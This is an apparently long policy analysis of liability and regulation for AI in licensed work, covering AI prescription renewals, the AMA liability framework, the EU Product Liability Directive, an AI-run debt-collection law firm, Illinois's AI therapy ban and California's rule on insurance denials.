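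By the court's reasoning, the developer, HeartWise, escaped liability because the widow's complaint alleged that someone interpreted the tests negligently, which was not HeartWise's job, and never alleged that the company designed the programme badly. This is narrower than Bettelheim's explanation, which is that HeartWise's licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The widow's own cardiology expert declined to criticise HeartWise and blamed the clinic for using a programme built for people in their fifties on a man of 29.

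The decision is therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat an AI that makes the decision itself. A company whose agent interviews the patient and sends the order can hardly argue that someone else was responsible for interpretation. But the case shows that the outcome depends heavily on what the patient alleges and what the experts are willing to say. It also suggests that a company takes a legal risk by advertising its AI as being as good as a doctor, provided the patient can show that the claim influenced them.

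Prosecutors have had more success than patients against the makers of prescribing software. In 2020 Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health records software, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations by the US government. It had taken money from an opioid manufacturer to design alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. The company had to pay even though doctors made the final decision on each prescription. But the case involved corruption, so it is little guide to liability for honest mistakes.

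### The moral crumple zone

The prescriber of record risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447.

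In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, a case that fits the idea. Uber settled with relatives of the victim. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but Uber had chosen to rely on a bored person to watch a machine that usually worked. The trials in which doctors reviewed AI advice suggest that a prescriber in the same position would often miss errors too.

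The AMA has taken up this argument on behalf of doctors. Its liability framework, published on 29 October 2026, gives separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the framework as building on the AMA's earlier guidance about how organisations should govern clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control.

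Two weeks later, Bettelheim reports, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. A hospital, insurer or other organisation that requires doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. In one of the AMA's examples, much like the lisinopril case, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may have no way to verify them.

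The principle is sound. In the lisinopril case, the company decided what the agent would ask, and the reviewing doctor couldn't change that. But a broad shield for doctors who use a product "as intended" would protect a doctor who spends 30 seconds on each file, if that is what the company intends. Such a rule might have helped the doctors at Done. A narrower version would protect doctors only for missing information they could not reasonably have obtained. It would cover a result hidden in another hospital's records, but not a potassium result that the doctor could see was missing and could have asked for.

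The AMA also represents the doctors who would benefit. Prescribers in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues likewise held organisations more responsible than individuals, so the profession's preference is clear. Patients, however, might reasonably want the doctor to face some consequences if a prescription causes harm.

### Contracts that move the bill

The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Under such a clause, a clinic that rents an AI may have to reimburse the vendor for damages the vendor pays to patients. The patient can still sue either of them, but the clause determines who finally pays. A vendor that expects its customers to reimburse it has less reason to fix its product. Cohen warns that these agreements can also make a lawsuit harder, because the defendants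 may fight each other over who should pay.

Most of these contracts are private, so there is little evidence on how common the clauses are in medicine. TermScout, a contract-analysis company, found in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors in general capped their own liability, while only 38% capped their customers'. Under Doctronic's old $200 cap, the man in hospital would have recovered at most 0.2% of his loss.

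States have good reason to void liability caps and disclaimers in patients' contracts, and to give two companies more freedom to set terms between themselves if both have enough insurance. A patient who needs medicine within days is in no position to negotiate, whereas a clinic, at least a large one, can bargain with a vendor.

### The European Union's new rule

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon settle several questions that American courts have left open. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial modification can bring a product under the new one.

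The man would not have to show that the company was careless. He would have to prove that the agent was defective, that he suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive helps him with the proof in three ways:

- Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs.
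- If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If the case is so complex that he still faces excessive difficulty, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as he shows that they are likely.

The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, and it can remain liable for defects caused by later updates under its control.

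European law differs most from Utah's in how it treats shared fault. A European manufacturer owes the patient no less when a third party, such as the family doctor, also contributed to the harm. The man could collect the full $100,000 from the company, which would then have to pursue the doctor for a share. In Utah, he would have to pursue each of them.

The directive doesn't cover medical services, so courts still use national law to decide whether the doctor was negligent. No EU country lets software prescribe by itself, so in a European case a doctor would usually have signed the prescription, and the company would say that the doctor caused the harm. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

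### What each rule would encourage

The main proposals are to make the company liable, share liability among everyone involved, or pay patients from a compensation fund. They differ in who pays and in how much incentive they give the company to send doubtful cases to a doctor.

In the earlier escalation example, a doctor's review cost the company $20 and prevented $300 of harm on average. The share of that harm the company would pay for depends on the liability rule and on how many injured patients claim. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert et al., 2000) found that 97% of patients injured by negligent hospital care did not sue.

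| Rule | Expected cost to the company of skipping the review |
|---|---|
| Company pays for all harm, every patient claims | $300 |
| Company pays a third, every patient claims | $100 |
| Company pays for all harm, 3% of patients claim | $9 |
| Company pays a third, 3% of patients claim | $3 |
| Fund with the same levy for every company | $0 |
| Fund whose levy follows each company's record, half of harms found | $150 |

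(The figures are illustrative. Severe injuries lead to claims more often than minor ones, which would raise the third and fourth rows.)

On these figures, a company that no one sues gains $20 each time it does not escalate a case, although the Office says it writes its agreements so that "a company gains nothing by escalating less".

A company that had to pay for every harmful error would want to know how carefully its reviewers read, and might test them with false cases. It might also stop serving patients with kidney disease, including some who have no other way to renew a prescription. If doctors had to pay only for negligent errors, clinics might keep using them for tasks that the AI did more safely.

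Shared liability gives the reviewing doctor a reason to pay attention, and the AMA's liability shield might weaken that reason. Shared liability works best under prior review, because the doctor can stop the order. Under a sampling audit, it mostly gives the company someone else to blame and makes the patient's case longer and more expensive.

A compensation fund would serve patients best. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s. A tax on each dose pays for it, and claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. If 1 prescription renewal in 100,000 caused $100,000 of harm, a levy of $1 per renewal, a quarter of Doctronic's $4 fee, would cover the claims. A flat levy would charge careless and careful companies the same, so the rate would have to vary with each company's safety record. The fund's officials would also have to decide which illnesses a renewal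 caused, which is as hard for them as for a jury.

The best rule is probably to make the company liable for every harmful error its agent makes, and the doctor liable only for negligence in the cases and protocols they actually reviewed. But the third row of the table suggests that even full liability does little if injured patients don't realise what caused their injuries. The man in hospital may assume that his kidneys simply failed. States could require companies to check their renewals against later hospital admissions and to tell patients when the medicine may have been the cause.

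## AI in law, psychotherapy and insurance decisions

Regulators in other fields have also had to decide how much licensed work an AI may do. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has authorised a law firm that provides services through AI. Illinois has banned AI from acting as a therapist, and California requires a licensed clinician to make any insurance decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The human check comes at a different point in each field, largely because mistakes do different kinds of damage.

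### A law firm that collects small debts

Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded Garfield.Law to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. A plumber owed £3,000 by a customer, for example, could use it if hiring a lawyer would cost too much to be worthwhile.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield handles the plumber's unpaid invoice. The plumber uploads the invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether he has a claim and whether it is too old, and looks at company records to see if a business debtor is solvent. It then offers to send a "polite chaser" for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. The plumber reviews the facts in the letter before it goes out, and the letter discloses that Garfield is an AI. If the debtor replies, Garfield asks the plumber about the reasons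 given and drafts a response. If the debtor still doesn't pay, Garfield can issue a claim, apply for judgment by default or respond to a defence, and prepare the documents and written argument for a trial.

The SRA took eight months to approve the firm and set out the safeguards in its 2025 announcement of the decision. Garfield may take a step only with the client's approval. It can't propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases. The SRA also sought reassurance about quality checks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and the firm agreed to watch claims more closely during the launch. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry a minimum level of insurance.

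The client's approval is a different safeguard from a professional's. The plumber knows what work he did and what the customer agreed to pay, so he may check the facts better than a lawyer would. But he probably won't notice if the letter names the wrong company or the claim is out of time. The bar on case law works like a hard stop, and it does little harm here because most disputes over an unpaid invoice don't depend on precedent.

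The rule on named solicitors is much stricter than Utah's treatment of the doctor named on Doctronic's prescriptions. Utah agreed not to discipline that doctor merely for being the named prescriber. The rule on solicitors may be fairer than it seems, because Garfield's solicitors work for the company that built the system and can presumably get it changed.

### From checking everything to checking a sample

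When Garfield launched, Young told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking every output, which wouldn't be viable if the service grew substantially. He planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. Unlike Utah's later pilots, which have pass marks, the SRA's announcement gives no score that Garfield must reach before that change.

*Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that nearly a year later, lawyers were still checking every document a language model had helped create. Garfield combines the language model with a system of fixed rules that has overall control. Young said that lawyers rarely had to change anything, and that human checking might soon add more risk than it removes.

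Young could be right, since the trials of doctors reviewing AI advice showed that a reviewer can make good work worse. But a low rate of changes only shows that lawyers usually agreed with the AI, and it has the same weakness as Utah's agreement rate. To support his claim, Young would have to show that the changes lawyers did make were usually wrong.

Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reported that by the summer of 2026, users had started more than 600 claims with Garfield, which had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for them. If lawyers had found no serious error in 600 claims, the true rate could still be up to 0.5% by the rule of three. At that rate, even if every serious error lost the client £10,000, the average loss would be £50 per claim. An insurer could easily cover that, so checking only a sample of cases is much easier to defend for these claims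 than for apixaban prescriptions.

The same report describes Garfield's first win at trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield produced the claim, the reply to a counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle. A human barrister argued the case at a three-hour hearing, and the judge awarded the full sum. The case depended on an oral agreement, so it was harder than chasing an undisputed invoice. However, Slaughter and May note that the judgment is unreported, so outsiders can't tell how much the AI's preparation contributed. One win also doesn't show how often Garfield makes mistakes.

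### How a solicitor should supervise

In March 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Mazur* that people who are not authorised to conduct litigation may carry out litigation tasks for a solicitor, as long as the solicitor keeps responsibility and exercises proper control. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that the regulator's guidance grew from nine pages to 24 as a result.

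Under the SRA's new guidance, *Effective supervision*, the amount of checking depends on the risk. A supervisor might need some awareness of every file in high-risk work, but a small sample may be enough when the work is standardised and broadly low-risk. The sample should include work that the junior did not ask the supervisor to look at. The same advice would suit AI agents, because an agent can't escalate an error it hasn't noticed.

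In one of the guidance's fictional cases, six paralegals use a template to advise clients on leases from a housing developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template. The partner in charge looks only at the tricky questions the paralegals bring to her, so the mistake goes unnoticed for more than five years. The firm is fined £15,000. An AI agent following an outdated rule could repeat an error in the same way, probably across many more clients.

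The guidance also requires "appropriate human review" of work that AI helps produce, without specifying whether reviewing a sample is enough. The *Mazur* ruling doesn't settle this either, because it concerned people working under a solicitor.

The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice issued in August, states that AI has no separate legal personality and that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. A solicitor who puts an invented case before a court can't use reliance on AI as a defence. The Law Gazette reported that the SRA had received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. Those reports concern the whole profession, and the coverage doesn't link them to Garfield.

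In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which works on immigration. Its software applies fixed rules to questions such as visa eligibility and flags questions of judgement, such as a person's credibility, for a human, so escalation depends on the type of question rather than the AI's confidence. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that such a system might fail to recognise that an exception applies. Immigration cases can also have far higher stakes than small-debt claims, and the SRA's guidance gives deportation as an example of a serious risk. It would be reasonable to expect closer checking at LawFairy than at Garfield, but an SRA spokesperson said only that the regulator had authorised LawFairy in the same way as any other law firm.

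### Illinois keeps therapy for people

Illinois is much more restrictive about therapy. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the governor signed on 1 August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. It defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health".

A therapist may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary support. Supplementary support includes keeping therapy notes, finding referrals, and analysing anonymised data for trends, subject to the therapist's review. If the AI works on a recorded or transcribed session, the client must receive written notice of its purpose and give explicit consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

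The therapist may not let an AI:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate with clients therapeutically, which includes offering empathy to someone in distress
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

An AI can therefore draft a treatment plan that the therapist reviews before it is used, but the therapist must talk with the client. This makes sense because a conversation affects the client immediately. For example, a therapist who reads a transcript the next day can't take back what the AI told a suicidal client the night before.

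The ban on detecting mental states is harder to justify. It has no exception for tools that only alert the therapist, so it would apparently rule out software that scans a transcript for signs of suicidal thinking. In Utah, by contrast, Legion's AI must check for such signs before it renews an antidepressant. The Illinois Act also leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so it is unclear how the rules apply to a psychiatrist who offers therapy.

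The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) enforces the Act. After a hearing, any person or company that breaks it can face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. If each client counted as one violation, a service that had treated 1,000 people could owe up to $10 million.

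IDFPR (2025) can investigate any suspected violation, but Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* describes enforcement that relies on complaints from the public. By early December 2026, no fine seems to have been publicly reported. Companies may still be violating the law, since a user who likes an AI therapist has little reason to report it. The law did lead Ash, an AI therapy service, to block users in Illinois while it waited for clarity about the rules.

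Those users can still describe the same problems to a general-purpose chatbot. The company behind the chatbot could argue that it doesn't offer therapy, and the Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. The law may remove products designed for mental health while leaving people with chatbots that weren't. Supporters could reply that people trust a product more when it is sold as therapy, so they may rely on it instead of seeking treatment. Both effects are plausible, and it would help to know what Ash's Illinois users did next.

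IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) also lists protecting the jobs of behavioural health providers among the law's benefits, so safety was not the only motive. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim for a legislature, but it is no reason to think the ban makes patients safer.

### California and the decision to deny care

Health insurers often conduct utilization reviews to check whether the care a doctor has ordered is medically necessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024) limits the use of AI in these reviews. Since January 2025, an insurer that uses AI or other software may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity only if a licensed clinician makes the decision (PlainStamp, *California SB 1120*). According to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI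 in Health Plan Utilization Review*, the law appears to cover reviews before, during and after treatment, and it adds disclosure and audit requirements.

The duty is attached to denials because the two possible errors fall on different people. If the software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer pays for a scan that the patient's own doctor wanted. If it wrongly refuses one, the patient may miss a diagnosis, and the insurer saves money. An insurer already has good reason to avoid wrongful approvals, but much less reason to avoid wrongful denials. Letting software approve requests also gets patients their care sooner. (In *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* (2024), Tobey, Birrane and Kopans describe the law more broadly, as barring AI from making medical necessity determinations, which could arguably include approvals.)

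With prescriptions, wrongly approving is usually more dangerous than wrongly refusing. An AI that wrongly refuses to renew lisinopril sends the patient to a doctor, whereas one that wrongly renews it may put the patient in hospital. Both approaches fit the rule that a human should review the decisions where an error would hurt the patient most.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

A human decision protects patients only if the person making it considers the case. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated a system at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. An algorithm flagged claims for tests and procedures that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that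 signing a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. If each denial took five minutes, the total would be 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 75 doctors. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in that period.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that, because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody was denied care. The figures come from one insurer and predate California's law, and the algorithm was a simple matching list, not modern AI. Still, many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds, so requiring a human was not enough to prevent this.

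Pressure to work quickly may extend beyond this system. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleged that the company tracked how long its doctors spent on reviews and used their speed to help set raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors' work. The company gave each task a "handle time", which it described as an average. Day and others said it was the maximum a doctor should spend, according to the article as reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance.

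Patients rarely challenge a denial. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal one from this system. Across the industry, customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021, according to federal data cited by PBS News Hour. Nick van Terheyden challenged Cigna's denial of a $350 vitamin D test that his doctor had ordered, and being a doctor himself probably helped. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it about seven months after the test.

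Proper review might help patients mainly by making small denials too expensive. Cigna expected to save about $2.4 million a year by refusing 17,800 claims for one nerve test, or about $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for denying a claim could cost a few hundred dollars. An insurer that had to pay for that process would save money by approving most of these tests.

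California's law sets no minimum time for a review, so a clinician may still be able to sign denials very quickly. Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, found it hard to imagine that a review of a few seconds would satisfy California's older rule that insurers investigate claims thoroughly and fairly. Regulators could check whether reviews are this short by asking insurers how long they take.

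### The wave of state laws

In the first half of 2026, state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care. By the end of July, 33 had become law across 22 states, Tanner reported, citing Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. The 33 do not include the earlier California and Illinois laws. The previous year's count was also 33, in 21 states, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker Q3 Update* (2025).

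California's approach has spread more visibly than Illinois's ban. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. All of these laws prevent an algorithm from making the final decision to deny coverage. Utah's takes effect in January 2027, even though the state hopes to let AI renew prescriptions without a human. The two positions are consistent if legislators think a human is most needed when a company profits from refusing.

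Seven states also set rules for consumer chatbots in 2026, and many of those laws include mental health protections. Such rules could partly address the objection to the Illinois Act, because they cover the products people may turn to when a therapy app is unavailable.

### Undoing errors, noticing them and licensing firms

| Work | Can an error be undone? | Can the client notice it? | Does the regulator license firms? |
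|---|---|---|---|
| Small debt claims, England and Wales | Usually, with money | Errors of fact, but often not errors of law | Yes, as well as solicitors |
| Therapy, Illinois | Often not | Often not | The Act relies on personal licences but can penalise companies |
| Insurance denials, California | Yes, if only the bill is in dispute; lost time can do lasting harm | The denial, but not always that it is wrong | Yes, and clinicians hold their own licences |
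| Prescription renewals, Utah | Sometimes, if someone notices early | Often only once symptoms appear | No general licence; the pilots use contracts |

Garfield has the easiest conditions for autonomy. Its worst errors mostly cost money, which insurance can replace, and the debtor has a strong reason to look for mistakes. If Garfield claims too much, the debtor is likely to object, and a judge may have to decide. No one has a similar incentive to find fault with a prescription renewal. This protection is incomplete, because a debtor who doesn't understand the letter may pay without objecting.

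Therapy is at the other extreme. A client may feel better after a conversation that encourages a harmful belief, so client satisfaction is a poor sign of quality. This supports a stricter rule for therapy than for debt collection, though not necessarily one as strict as Illinois's.

Licensing firms as well as individuals lets a regulator act when no individual made the mistake. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) can act against a firm for seriously inadequate supervision even if no client has suffered direct harm. Each firm must also have a compliance officer, and its managers share responsibility for following the rules. A medical board that licenses only people would first have to find a careless doctor, and there might not be one if the software was at fault. The Cicero Institute's model act would license companies that run clinical AI, but the SRA's system also keeps named professionals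 accountable.

Lund nevertheless doubts that existing complaints systems are ready for services in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. A licence also offers little protection if the regulator doesn't look at how the firm works. Cigna, a regulated insurer, sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many of these claims they had handled. The company's own spreadsheets contained evidence of hurried review, but it became public only when reporters obtained them.
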